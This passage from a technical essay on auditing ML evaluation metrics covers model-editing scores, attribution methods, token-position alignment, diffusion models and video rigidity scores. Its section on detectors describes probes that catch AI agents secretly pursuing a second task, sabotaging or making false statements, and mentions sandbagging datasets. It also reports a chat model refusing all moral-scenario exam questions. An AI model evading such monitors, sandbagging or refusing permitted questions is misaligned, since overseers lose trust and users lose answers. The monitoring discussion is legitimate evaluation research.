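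The consistent ranking is stronger evidence than the response to the penalty. The penalty limits how much an edit changes activations, so any measure of changed outputs should follow it to some extent. Both new measures also use only the first token of the answer, a limitation that Liu and colleagues acknowledge. If both models begin with "The", the overlap can be perfect even if the rest of their answers differ. A method can also score well by doing little. WISE, one of the ten methods, had a top-1 overlap of 97.7% on the counterfactual data, but only 18.0% of its edits worked. MEMIT had an overlap of 76.8% and a success rate of 97.4%.

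I would use the new measures alongside a comparison of full answers, and always next to the success rate. Where only the older scores are available, Park and Jo advise reading them relative to the score before the edit.

The choice of test questions matters as much as the formula. Some researchers use MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, to check whether editing has damaged a model. *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025) compares MMLU with questions written to test locality. The smallest gap between an edited model and the original was 1.17% on MMLU and 16.56% on the locality questions. A multiple-choice exam can miss much of the change because a model's wording and confidence can shift without affecting the option it picks.

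An auditor should therefore test prompts that vary in how closely they relate to the edit. For the Humphrey example, these would cover other employees of the Illinois Institute, people who really work at MIT, unrelated facts, ordinary text, and behaviours that matter for safety, such as refusals. The auditor should check the worst results in each group as well as the average, because large damage to a few prompts barely changes an average over thousands.

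### Scores for explanations of inputs

An input explanation ranks words or pixels by how much they contributed to a prediction. As with the deletion test, redundancy is a problem for any score computed by removing only one feature. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) gives the example of the review "This movie is great, superb and beautiful", where removing any one word of praise doesn't change the prediction.

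Two widely used scores remove or add words in sequence. Let f be the model's confidence, x the full text of L words, x₋ₗ the text without its l top-ranked words, and x₊ₗ the text with only those words. Then

comprehensiveness = (1/(L + 1)) Σₗ [f(x) − f(x₋ₗ)]

sufficiency = (1/(L + 1)) Σₗ [f(x) − f(x₊ₗ)]

with l running from 0 to L. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good. Suppose f is 1 if the text contains any word of praise and 0 otherwise. The review has seven words, so each score averages eight terms:

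| Order of the ranking | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three words of praise, then the rest | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| Two words of praise, the rest, then the third | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Four neutral words, then the praise | 0.125 | 0.625 |

Comprehensiveness gives the same low score to a ranking that puts two of the three praise words at the top and a ranking that puts all three last. Sufficiency separates those two rankings, but doesn't distinguish a ranking that puts all the praise words at the top from one that puts only some of them there. An auditor needs both scores when the input contains redundant evidence.

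Deleting words, like deleting pixels, can make the input unnatural. In *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021) point out that the model never trained on such fragments. The problem is worse for models that analyse grammar, because deleting a word can change the structure of the whole sentence.

One proposed score keeps every word and measures the smallest change to the top-ranked words' vectors that flips the prediction. Switching to this score can change which method comes out ahead. On a BERT sentiment classifier, occlusion, which ranks words by the effect of removing each one, beat a simple gradient method on comprehensiveness (0.498 against 0.371), but the gradient method won on the new score, where lower is better (0.546 against 0.655). This is not surprising, because each method did better on the score that resembles it. Occlusion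 and comprehensiveness both measure the effect of removing words, while the gradient method and the new score both measure sensitivity to small changes.

Localisation scores for images compare a heat map with a hand-drawn outline of the object. The Pointing Game checks whether the map's highest point falls inside the outline. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the area that the map and the outline share by the total area they cover. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao et al., 2025) lists both as measures of fidelity to the model, but they measure fidelity only if the evidence the model uses lies inside the object.

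Zhou and Shah cite skin cancer detectors that rely on surgical markings, which may lie outside the lesion. An accurate heat map would highlight the ink next to the lesion and wrongly fail the Pointing Game. A map that covered only the lesion would get a perfect score and hide the detector's reliance on ink. A deletion score could do better because it needs no outline, but the replacement pixels might introduce a new error, such as a dark patch that looks like another marking.

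There is a reasonable defence of using deletion scores to compare explanations. If the scores rewarded nonsense, a search for the highest-scoring explanation should find nonsense. Zhou and Shah ran such a search on a sentiment classifier, maximising comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. The explanations it found scored 0.720, compared with 0.649 for the best existing method and 0.006 for random rankings. They also did well on average on other scores and competitively on tests with known answers, and there was no strong evidence that they exploited quirks of the model.

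This supports using deletion scores to choose between explanation methods for the same model, with the same deletion procedure, but it doesn't make small differences meaningful. When Wan and colleagues compared twelve heat-map methods, the deletion scores ranged from 0.088 to 0.177. Two well-known methods, GradCAM and AblationCAM, scored 0.1769 and 0.1751, and a different replacement could easily reverse a gap that small.

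Before using a localisation score, an auditor should check that the prediction stays the same when the background is replaced and changes when the object is replaced. If the background affects the prediction, the object's outline is the wrong standard. For deletion scores, the auditor should repeat the comparison with several replacements, such as a blur, the average colour and a realistic fill, and rely only on differences that appear with all of them.

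## Testing whether the same token position means the same thing

If each word is one token, token 3 is "lasted" in "The war lasted from 1453 to 14" but "Plague" in "The Black Plague lasted from 1453 to 14". The two-word name moves "lasted" and every word after it one position later. A score averaged over both sentences at token 3 therefore mixes a verb with half of a name.

Researchers index activations by position because networks store one activation per layer and position in each run. The easiest way to combine 500 examples is therefore to stack the arrays and average each cell. Averaging this way is harmless if all the examples follow one template and each blank takes the same number of tokens in every example. It goes wrong when inputs differ in length, when a chat format adds tokens at the start, or when a reply opens with "Sure" instead of the answer. Whether positions line up also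 depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) ran one task in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* only on GPT-2 small because the tokenizer of Llama-3-8B did not fit the setup.

### Effects that cancel across positions

Automatic searches for circuits often ignore position and give each edge one score for the whole input. If an edge has an effect of +1 at one position and −1 at another, its average is zero, the same as for an edge that does nothing. Averaging also penalises edges that act in only one place, as edge C does here:

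| Edge | Effects at four positions | Average | Average ignoring signs | Largest effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | +1, −1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.8, 0, 0, 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The plain average ranks B first and A last. Averaging absolute values moves A to the top but still ranks C below B, even though C matters much more at the one position where it acts.

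Haklay and colleagues measured both problems in GPT-2 small on the John-and-Mary task, using attribution patching to estimate the effects. They ranked the edges twice, once keeping the signs when adding up the effects across positions in a prompt and once ignoring them. The two rankings disagreed on 17.1% of the top 1% of edges. Applying one ranking method to different subsets of the data changed only 3.9%, so sampling noise doesn't explain the disagreement. The second problem was about as large. Ranking edges by the sum of the effect sizes and ranking them by the largest effect in each prompt produced top lists that differed by 17.5%, compared with 3.6% across subsets.

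The method scores each edge separately at every position and adds edges between positions, which the standard version lacks. An attention head compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier token, and the result determines how much information it copies from that earlier token's value vector. For each of these vectors, the method substitutes the one from the corrupted run, recalculates the head's output exactly, and multiplies the change by the gradient. The last step is still a linear approximation and needs the same checks as any other linear approximation.

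The first test used prompts of the same length and structure, such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", which the model should continue with a number above 41. Position-aware circuits were about as faithful as position-free ones but had orders of magnitude fewer edges. Part of this reduction comes from how edges are counted, since a position-free circuit has to include an edge at every position or at none.

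### Grouping tokens by role

For inputs of different lengths, Haklay and colleagues use a schema, which divides every prompt into consecutive spans and labels each span with its role. "War" and "Black Plague" would both be the subject. If A and B are two spans, x is one of N prompts and g is the score of an edge between two tokens, the score of an edge between the spans is

g(A → B) = (1/N) Σₓ Σ g(i → j), with i running over the tokens of A in x and j over the tokens of B

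The method then searches for a circuit over spans instead of tokens. To test the circuit's faithfulness, it translates the circuit back into the tokens of each prompt. The experiments covered three tasks, one of which used sentences with varied wording from a gender-bias test. On every task, the position-aware circuits became highly faithful at much smaller sizes than the position-free ones.

The researchers also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write and apply schemas, since writing one by hand takes knowledge of the task. When Claude saw only the prompts, it put all four digits of the starting year into one span. The human schema had separated the first two digits from the last two, which play different roles in the task. Claude made the same split when it also received a list of the tokens that most affected the studied model's output. Circuits built from these better-informed schemas were about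 as faithful as those built from human schemas. They were slightly more faithful for Llama-3-8B on the John-and-Mary task, possibly because the human schema came from work on GPT-2 small.

A schema assumes that all the tokens in a span have the same role, so it needs its own row in the ledger. The formula still adds signed effects, so +1 on "Black" and −1 on "Plague" would cancel. The spans must also appear in the same order in every example, so "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat was chased by the dog" can't share a schema that labels the chaser and the chased. The automatic version drops examples that the language model fails to label validly, up to 10% of the data. An auditor should look at the dropped examples, because the circuit may not describe them.

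### When the relevant positions change with every input

Some tasks have no fixed layout to align. In *InversionView*, Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer to count letters. For the input "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:", the correct answer is 8, the number of times "v" appears before the bar. The model was right on 99.53% of test inputs. In the first layer, the "v" after the bar attends to all the earlier copies of "v" and collects their count. In the second layer, the colon copies the count from that "v", and the network outputs it.

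The relevant positions here are 1, 2, 6, 9, 10, 11, 13 and 15, and they differ from string to string. Each string mixes three letters in random order. If the target is equally likely to be any of the three, each position before the bar matters in a third of the strings. An average by position would therefore be flat, and would wrongly suggest that the network uses every letter a little. A schema doesn't help, because a span has to be consecutive and the copies of "v" are scattered among other letters.

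Huang and colleagues describe two flawed ways to draw a circuit for such a task. A single circuit would connect every position to one node and hide how that node selects the right letters. Separate circuits for each input would not scale, and someone would still have to explain how the network forms them. They instead followed two tokens that every input contains, the colon and the target letter after the bar, wherever these fell. In their explanation of the first layer, the target attends to its earlier copies. This is a rule for finding positions, so it applies to strings of any length.

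When activations were patched in from strings that differed in one letter, patching the attention output at either of the two tokens was enough to account for the whole effect. But patching from randomly chosen strings, which could differ in length, showed that the network also used cues based on position. An auditor who compares only inputs of equal length can therefore miss a network's reliance on position.

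The same function can also appear at several positions. In GPT-2 small, one of the heads that copies the right name at the end of the John-and-Mary sentence also copies it at the word "gave", where a name could come next. A score computed only at the final token would miss this.

### The first token of an answer

MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25%. A common way to mark them was to compare the probabilities a model gave to A, B, C and D as the first token of its reply. This takes one forward pass and nobody has to interpret any text, but it assumes the reply starts with the answer.

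This assumption often fails for chat models. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) found that when Llama-2-7B-Chat answered opinion-survey questions, its most probable first letter differed from its written choice in up to 66.2% of cases. Some replies began with a phrase such as "Sure", and others declined to answer. Stricter instructions reduced the mismatch in most models but did not remove it. Adding an example that ended in "Answer: C" usually increased the mismatch. With that example, C was Llama-2-70B-Chat's most probable first letter about 85% of the time, but its written answers were spread more evenly.

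A follow-up, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), *Look at the Text*, compared both ways of scoring on MMLU:

| Model | Mismatch | Score by first token | Score by written answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-7B-Instruct | 56.8% | 30.2 | 50.8 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 51.4% | 34.9 | 43.1 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 35.3% | 40.2 | 47.6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2 | 53.6 |

When scored by its first token, Gemma looks only slightly better than guessing because it usually starts with "Answer:", which makes the letter the third token. Reading the third token instead made the results slightly more robust to changes in the question, but still less robust than the written answers. In the last row, Mistral's two scores are almost equal even though the two methods disagree on one question in ten, so similar averages don't show that the methods agree on individual questions.

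Scores based on written answers can mislead too. Llama-2-7B-Chat refused every MMLU question about moral scenarios, so its written-answer score on that subject fell sharply. That score accurately reflects what a user receives, but it may understate what the model knows.

These findings are now mostly of historical interest, because most frontier models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the first token they produce isn't a choice between options. Scoring the finished reply avoids the problem. For example, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) sampled ten replies to each MMLU question and kept only the questions on which all ten gave the same letter. Next-token scores are still common in circuit research, for example to compare "Mary" with "John" as the next word. They work there because the prompt stops just before the name and each name is a single token.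 Both conditions need to be rechecked for every new model.

### Supplying the correct tokens during scoring

Researchers who edit facts in a model often score the result with teacher forcing, where the scorer always supplies the correct earlier tokens, whatever the model predicted. Let x be the question, y the target answer and ŷ the model's choices:

teacher forcing: ŷᵢ = most likely token after x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁

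free generation: ŷᵢ = most likely token after x, ŷ₁, …, ŷᵢ₋₁

Suppose an edit should make a model answer "Horacio Coppola", but the edited model writes "Walter Klein". Under free generation, the edit scores zero. Under teacher forcing, the model's first choice, "Walter", is still wrong, but the scorer then supplies "Horacio", the model continues with "Coppola", and the edit scores 50%.

Teacher forcing can't make a wrong answer look completely right, because if the model's top choice is correct at every step given the correct earlier tokens, greedy decoding starts with the same answer. Partial credit inflates teacher-forced scores, and so does stopping the model as soon as it reaches the target's length.

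Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters in *The Mirage of Model Editing*. Earlier papers had reported success rates of about 96%. The average was 38.5% when six editing methods were used to correct Llama-2-7B-Chat's mistakes on ordinary trivia and search questions and the model then answered freely. Harder questions explain little of the drop, since on ZsRE the average across three models was 95.6% with the usual scoring and 43.8% with free answers.

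They then changed one part of the scoring at a time, using Llama-3-8B and 3,000 questions. The table shows their results, averaged over five editing methods.

| Change in scoring | Question alone | Question with task instructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From teacher forcing to free generation | 97.1% → 93.1% | 80.5% → 61.3% |
| From stopping at the target's length to stopping naturally | 90.6% → 29.8% | 54.5% → 34.4% |

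The first row gives credit for partial matches. In the second, another language model judges each answer as right or wrong, so the rows start from different values. When the prompt contains only the question, the stopping rule causes nearly all of the drop in score. When the prompt also includes instructions, each change lowers the score by about 20 points.

Edited models often produced the target and then kept generating text. One kept repeating "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", and another wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd" where the target was "April 1st". Whether this counts as a failed edit depends on what the metric is meant to measure. The model may have learned the new fact even though its reply is unusable, and a low score for the complete reply doesn't distinguish this from a model that didn't learn the fact.

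Some researchers now report both scores. In *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, Jung, Son and Lim (2026) made a long series of edits to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An existing method, AlphaEdit, scored 0.912 on the MQuAKE dataset with teacher forcing and 0.604 with free generation. Their own method scored 0.937 and 0.830, so the two methods would have looked nearly equal with teacher forcing alone. Applying a fixed discount to the teacher-forced score would not solve this, because the gap varies between methods and can even reverse. A revised version of ROME, which had almost completely failed by the end of the series, scored 0.026 with teacher forcing and 0.074 without it.

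### Where a detector reads

Probes that monitor AI agents often read activations at the last token, which may close a command in one transcript and end a sentence in another. Hollinsworth and colleagues, who trained probes to detect false statements and sabotage, gave that token a fixed role. After each of the agent's actions, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and filled in the reply, once as "Yes" and once as "No", so the probe always read an answer to the same question. The score was the difference between the probe's two outputs.

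They compared probes that read only the last token of the filled-in reply with probes that read the whole added question and reply. They tested both kinds on 14 scenarios in which some agents had secretly received a second task. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful step scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. On most of the larger models, all the probes were within 0.05 of each other. Kimi K3 was the exception:

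| Probe | What it reads | AUROC on Kimi K3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | Last token | 0.89 |
| Small neural network | Last token | 0.94 |
| Two more complex designs | Added question and reply | 0.98 each |

The linear probe ranks 11% of such pairs wrongly, compared with 2% for the probes that read more tokens. The longer span doesn't account for the whole difference, because the small neural network scored 0.05 higher than the linear probe when reading the same token. Hollinsworth and colleagues considered whether the gap arises because Kimi K3's chat format keeps the agent's earlier reasoning in context. But when they kept that reasoning for another model, Nemotron-3, the longer span gave no advantage. The cause remains unknown, and good last-token results on the other large models would not have predicted the gap.

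Rewording the added question mattered most in small models, changing a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 on Qwen3.5-2B but by at most 0.06 on Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion parameters or more. A fixed question makes the same token position mean the same thing across inputs only if the model responds to the question's meaning rather than its phrasing. The probes for prompt injections had no fixed question to read from, and their accuracy fell towards chance a few hundred tokens after the suspicious passage.

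### Models that do not write from left to right

In an ordinary language model, the tenth token of a reply is also the tenth one the model chooses. Diffusion language models fill in many positions at once over a series of steps. As Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Token Positions*, such a model can therefore settle tokens in a different order from the one in which they appear. It can fix a word near the end in its first step and leave the opening word undecided until much later. An "early token" could then be one near the start of the reply or one settled in an early step, and a score indexed only by position doesn't distinguish between the two.

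DiffusionGemma, a diffusion model from Google DeepMind, starts from a canvas of 256 random tokens. At each step it predicts a token for every position, keeps its highest-confidence predictions and replaces the others with new random tokens. It usually stops after 12 to 16 steps. For a longer reply, it finishes one canvas before starting the next. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) compares it with the corresponding Gemma 4 model, which writes from left to right.

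Two of their examples show how the contents of a position can shift. In the first, they asked the model how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told it to answer before giving its reasoning. At one step, the model gave about equal weight to a one-digit and a two-digit answer. The longer answer would move every later word along by one position, so each later position held a mixture of two neighbouring words. In the second, the model had to continue a number sequence and write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to calculate the next numbers, and only then replaced it, so the 3 did not appear in the finished reply.

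Some methods for studying ordinary models did carry over. One measures opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through a state people can read. DiffusionGemma's depth was 28.6 times Gemma 4's if the states between steps count as unreadable, but only 1.1 times if they count as readable. The argument for counting them as readable rests on two experiments. Besides the tokens, the model passes a vector for each position from one step to the next. Engels and colleagues reduced the information in each vector to the tokens with a probability above 3%, and performance on coding, mathematics and science tests did not fall. Even in the first steps, more than 85% of these tokens matched the finished text in some way.

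The matching rule was loose. A token counted as a match if it appeared in the finished text within ten positions, or if it was among the 50 nearest neighbours of a token that did. Common words will sometimes pass by chance. Matching the same tokens against an unrelated reply would show how often this happens and make the 85% easier to interpret.

They also tested monitorability, which is how well a second model can infer facts about a model's behaviour from what it writes. DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 scored about the same, but the comparison leaves out six datasets. Five of them (aime, memory_advice, scruples_first_person, scruples_suggest_right and wmdp_sandbagging) test whether a monitor can detect how a change in the prompt affects the model's reasoning. At least one of the two models reacted too little to the change, so there was no effect to detect. The sixth, flaky_tools_charxiv, needs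 examples of misbehaviour, and DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on it.

Leaving these datasets out was right, because a score on them would not have measured monitorability. But flaky_tools_charxiv was the only public dataset of its type, so the comparison has no result for that type of test. The replies also ran over many canvases, and DiffusionGemma works through canvases in order, much like an ordinary model. Reasoning that fits inside one canvas could be harder to monitor, which Engels and colleagues list as a limitation.

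The logit lens applies a model's output layer to an intermediate activation to see which tokens it favours. Engels and colleagues used it on the vectors passed between steps, but had trouble getting it to work well on the model's intermediate layers. They also leave open whether activation patching works across steps. Anyone who tries it will have to match both the position and the step, but two runs at the same step may still have settled different parts of their replies.

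### Running the tests

The tests change where things stand without changing what they mean:

1. Pad the input. Add neutral sentences of several lengths before the part that matters, so that all later positions shift. Include comparison pairs of unequal length, which revealed the position cues in the counting network.
2. Reorder it. Shuffle the answer options, or swap clauses whose order makes no difference, and track the content of the model's choice instead of its letter.
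3. Rephrase it. Try typos, synonyms and different instructions. If a detector uses a fixed question, try several versions of that question.
4. Align by role. Label the tokens, then calculate the score once by position number and once by role. For a circuit, also rank the edges with and without signs, and compare the difference with the difference between random subsets of the data.
5. Score free generation. Let the model write without access to the target until it stops by itself, and judge the whole reply. Record separately whether the right answer appeared before any extra text.
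6. For a diffusion model, record the step as well as the position, and repeat the test on replies that fit in one canvas.

The second and third tests need a measure of consistency. *Look at the Text* uses entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of repeated runs that give a particular answer. Entropy is 0 if the answer never changes, and 0.72 if four of five shuffles give one answer and the fifth gives another. When the options were reordered, Gemma-7B-Instruct's entropy was 0.87 when scored by first token and 0.56 when scored by written answer. Mistral's was 0.52 either way. So the written answers also depended on the order of the options, and scoring the text removed only the instability that came from reading the wrong token.

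That remaining instability comes from the model, so an auditor should check whether the model's full reply changed before treating a change in the score as a flaw in the score. If the score changes but the reply stays the same, the score depends on position, and the auditor should recalculate it by role. If both change, the score may be accurate, and the auditor should report its range across versions of the input instead of a single value.

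## Testing rigidity in scores of shape, motion and representation

An object is rigid if the distance between any two of its points stays the same however it moves, as with a brick but not a dog. Some scores for generated video assume rigidity and treat any change in these distances as an error. Scores that compare two networks often make a similar assumption about the networks' activations.

### A rigidity score for generated video

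A video world model generates video of how a scene would develop, often in response to a user's commands. Developers hope to use these models as simulators, for example to train robots, so they need to know whether the generated objects behave like physical ones. *Quantitative Video World Model Evaluation for Geometric-Consistency* (Wu, Pi and colleagues, 2026) introduces PDI-Bench, a benchmark that adds up errors in scale, motion and rigidity.

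For the rigidity term, software tracks points on an object and estimates their positions in three dimensions. For each chosen pair of points i and j, it computes

r_ij(t) = (distance in frame t) / (distance in the first frame)

The score for a frame is the spread of these ratios divided by their median:

score(t) = MAD(r_ij(t)) / median(r_ij(t))

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the ratios from their own median. The final score is the average over frames, and lower is better.

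Suppose software tracks four pairs of points on a person bending an arm. Two pairs lie within the upper arm, so their ratios stay at 1.0. The other two span the elbow, and their ratios fall to 0.7 and 0.6. The median ratio is 0.85, the deviations from it are 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.25, and the score is 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18. This score is a false alarm because the movement is normal.

Now suppose a parked car shrinks to half its size. Every ratio is 0.5, so the deviations are all zero and the score is a perfect 0. The car wrongly passes because the score divides by the median. This division is deliberate, because reconstructions from a single camera can drift in overall scale, and it keeps that drift from counting as deformation.

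The scale term is meant to catch the shrinking car. An object's height in the image multiplied by its distance from the camera should stay constant. If the height halves at an unchanged distance, the logarithm of the product changes by 0.69, a large error. But a car that shrinks and a car that drives away can look alike through a single camera. If the software wrongly places the shrunken car twice as far away, the product stays constant and the scale term misses the error too.

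Medians can also hide damage to part of an object. Suppose the front of a car melts, so that four of ten ratios fall to 0.3 while the other six stay at 1.0. The median ratio is 1.0 and the median deviation is 0, so the car gets a perfect score. In practice, measurement noise would raise the score slightly, but damage to a minority of the pairs would still add little.

### What real videos score

Real objects obey physics, so any error measured in a real video comes from the score or from the software that supplies its inputs. Wu and colleagues scored 15 real clips covering five kinds of motion. The table compares them with clips from Seedance 2.0, the generator with the best overall result. The last column shows the generator's rigidity error divided by the error for real clips.

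| Kind of motion | Real clips | Seedance 2.0 | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight towards or away from the viewer | 0.037 | 0.425 | 11.5 |
| Animals | 0.092 | 0.225 | 2.4 |
| Followed by a moving camera | 0.112 | 0.316 | 2.8 |
| Partly hidden for a moment | 0.125 | 0.443 | 3.5 |
| Turning | 0.275 | 0.254 | 0.9 |

The error for real clips varies more than sevenfold with the kind of motion. On turning objects, real clips had a higher error (0.2745) than clips from Seedance 2.0 (0.2542) and CogVideoX-3 (0.2600). A single threshold for all videos would therefore mostly separate turning objects from objects moving in a straight line.

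The high error for turning probably comes from wrong position estimates rather than from objects bending. The prompts for this category describe vehicles and a delivery robot, which hardly deform. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a single camera can't reliably separate rotation from movement towards or away from it, and that this sometimes adds noise. The accuracy of the position estimates is a separate assumption from rigidity and needs its own row in the ledger.

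The real animals scored fairly well, so the false alarm in the arm example did not show up in this small sample. This may be because the method tends to select points far from the object's outline, which on many animals lie on the torso. The same tendency would help a generated animal with a melting leg pass. Wu and colleagues say the rigid-body assumption makes the index less suitable for very flexible or shapeless subjects, but 15 clips are too few to show where that limit lies.

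The strongest evidence for the index comes from seven computer vision experts, who rated clips from 1 (realistic) to 10 (catastrophic failure). The combined index ranked the six generators in the same order as the experts did, with real video ahead of them all. But the scale term alone gives the same order. The rigidity term alone ranks HunyuanVideo second and Seedance 2.0 fifth, whereas the experts ranked them last and first, and its rank correlation with the experts is −0.2. In HunyuanVideo's index of 0.88, the weighted scale error contributes 0.74 and rigidity 0.04. The agreement with experts therefore supports the scale term, but provides almost no evidence about whether the rigidity term works.

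The exact match in order is also partly luck. The experts' averages for the top two generators were 2.96 and 2.97, so a few different clips could have reversed their order.

Failed measurements can also distort the score. If the software can't estimate three-dimensional positions, the benchmark uses distances in the flat image instead, which change when a rigid object turns. If no method works, the rigidity error defaults to 0, the best possible score. An auditor should count these clips separately and leave them out of the average.

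### Scoring moving objects separately

An obvious fix is to test for rigidity only in things that should be rigid. *Illusion or Integrity?* (Xue, Fei and colleagues, 2026) does this with GeoCon-Bench, which separates moving objects from the background and measures how many matched background points fit a single rigid scene seen by a moving camera. This avoids false alarms such as counting a passing cyclist as a warp in the street.

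The moving objects have a separate score, calculated between consecutive frames. The method divides each object into a grid and finds the typical movement in each cell. It then fits a single affine transformation (a combination of shifting, rotating, scaling and shearing) to the movements of all the cells. The score is the average squared difference between these movements and the ones the transformation predicts.

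Suppose an arm lies along a line, with cells at 0, 1, 2 and 3 and the elbow at 1. When the forearm lifts slightly, the cells move up by 0, 0, 1 and 2 pixels. The best straight-line fit predicts −0.3, 0.4, 1.1 and 1.8, with a mean squared error of 0.075. If the whole arm had swung from the shoulder, the cells would have moved by 0, 1, 2 and 3 pixels, and the error would have been 0. The bent elbow still counts as a fault because Xue and colleagues assume that each object, rather than the whole scene, is nearly rigid. Since an affine transformation includes scaling, an object that shrinks evenly gets a perfect score, as it does on PDI-Bench's rigidity term.

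The background score also depends on choosing between two geometric models, one for a camera that only rotates and one for a camera that also changes position. In clips whose prompts asked for rotation alone, the software detected a change of position in 50–63% of cases, depending on the generator. Either the generators didn't follow the prompts or the software was wrong, and generated clips have no true camera path against which to check. Real footage from a camera on a tripod would test the software, because the camera's position is known to be fixed.

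For jointed objects, an auditor can also specify which movements are allowed. *ArticulateArena* (He, She and colleagues, 2026) scores reconstructed objects, such as doors and drawers, for use in simulators. Earlier scores compared the numbers that describe each joint, but the same joint can be described in more than one way. A hinge that opens from 0° to 90° about an upward axis is identical to one that runs from −90° to 0° about a downward axis. A common score for the direction of motion gives this pair an error of 2, the worst possible value.

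He and colleagues instead represent each joint by the two ends of its travel, in either order, so the distance between the two descriptions of the hinge is 0. One version of their score weights errors by how far the part would move, so a 5° error in the axis counts fifty times as much for a one-metre door as for a two-centimetre knob. The method needs a correct model of the object to compare against, which is usually unavailable for generated video.

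### Dividing by a rigid counterpart

*StrideWorld* (Wang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) keeps the rigidity assumption but restricts the domain to scenes where it holds. Each video starts from a view of a static scene whose depth is known. As the model moves the camera, software tracks points in the scene. The benchmark uses half of these points to work out where the camera is. The score is the average angle between where the other half appear and where they would appear if the scene were rigid.

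Even a perfect video would not score zero, because tracking is noisy and the noise depends on resolution, frame rate and compression. Wang and colleagues therefore rendered the true, rigid scene along the same camera path and in the same video format, and divided the model's error by the error measured on this render. A ratio of 1 means that tracking noise accounts for all of the model's measured error.

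The division can separate models with nearly the same raw error. HY-World 1.5 and H3-World had errors of 0.33° and 0.32°, but their ratios were 7.3 and 1.6. These were the highest and lowest ratios among the 15 models, though two others, including Lyra 2.0, tied with H3-World. When Wang and colleagues let the depth of each point vary freely, Lyra 2.0's ratio fell to 1, while the others stayed at 1.2 or above. Lyra 2.0 had mostly kept its scenes rigid but got their depth wrong, so its 1.6 would be a false alarm if the metric is meant to measure deformation over time.

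Wang and colleagues also explain why many other benchmarks miss deformation. Those benchmarks reconstruct the scene from the generated frames and then check the frames against the reconstruction. A gradual warp can be built into the reconstruction, so the frames still match it. One such score distinguished only 3 of the 15 models from their rigid counterparts, whereas the new error score distinguished all 15. When Wang and colleagues added known amounts of deformation to rendered videos, the new score rose in proportion. It hardly responded to flicker or drifting textures.

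This is much stronger validation than agreement with a ranking of six generators, but it covers only static scenes, with moving objects left to future work. A bending arm needs a counterpart that bends correctly, so a rigid one can't help.

### Smooth motion is not evidence of physics

Motion scores have a similar problem, because they often treat smoothness as a sign of realism. PDI-Bench's motion term penalises sudden changes of direction. It gives a ball the maximum direction penalty when it bounces straight up, but no direction penalty if it sinks smoothly through the floor.

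Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026), in *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic*, study a score that makes the problem explicit. Their kinematic-consistency error compares each state that a world model predicts with a simple extrapolation from the state before, then averages the squared differences:

error = (1/T) Σ_t ‖x_{t+1} − kin(x_t)‖²

Here x_t might contain an object's height and vertical speed, and kin assumes that the speed stays constant. Forces change an object's speed, so a low value does not show that a prediction is consistent with physics. A falling ball gains about 0.245 m/s every 25 milliseconds, so a correct prediction has an error of about 0.06, while a model that ignores gravity and keeps the ball's speed constant has an error of 0.

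A high value is no better as evidence. The main test used DreamerV3, a world model trained on a simulated two-legged walker. Over 16 steps, the real simulation had an error of 0.000042 and DreamerV3's predictions had an error of 0.0077, about 180 times higher. Pure extrapolation scores 0 by definition, so the correct value lies between two wrong ones, and only running the real simulation could show where.

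Schäfer and colleagues therefore tested whether the error changes with the physics. They varied ground friction over a 17-fold range and let the model predict up to 64 steps. In the real simulation, a tenfold drop in friction came with about 1.7 times as much error. In the model's predictions, the error stayed flat, even though the walker's performance collapsed at low friction. Noise in the joint positions did affect the model's error, so the score was capable of changing.

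This suggests that the model had not learned how friction works, but the evidence is limited. The walker had trained at only one level of friction, so part of the real response came from it slipping on ground it was unprepared for. After the walker trained at all levels, the real response was about half as large and no longer differed from the model's by a statistically clear margin. The model also saw only five observations, or 125 milliseconds, before it had to predict. This is less than one gait cycle and may be too short to reveal how slippery the ground is. Linear probes for force and energy test the same claim from inside the network, and the two kinds of evidence would be stronger together.

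### Treating a representation as a rigid shape

To compare two networks, researchers give both the same n inputs. Each network's n activations form a cloud of points. Unit 7 in one network has no particular relation to unit 7 in the other, so the axes of the two clouds don't correspond. A useful measure therefore has to ignore some differences between the clouds.

Procrustes analysis rotates one cloud to fit the other as closely as possible. If the rows of X and Y hold the two networks' activations, it finds the rotation Q that minimises ‖XQ − Y‖. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) skips the rotation and compares how the inputs relate to one another within each cloud. With the average activation subtracted from both, the linear version is

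CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The table gives the effect of changing one of two identical clouds, using the version of Procrustes that first centres both clouds and scales them to the same size. The last row assumes four points at the corners of a square.

| Change to one cloud | Procrustes similarity | Linear CKA |
| --- | --- | --- |
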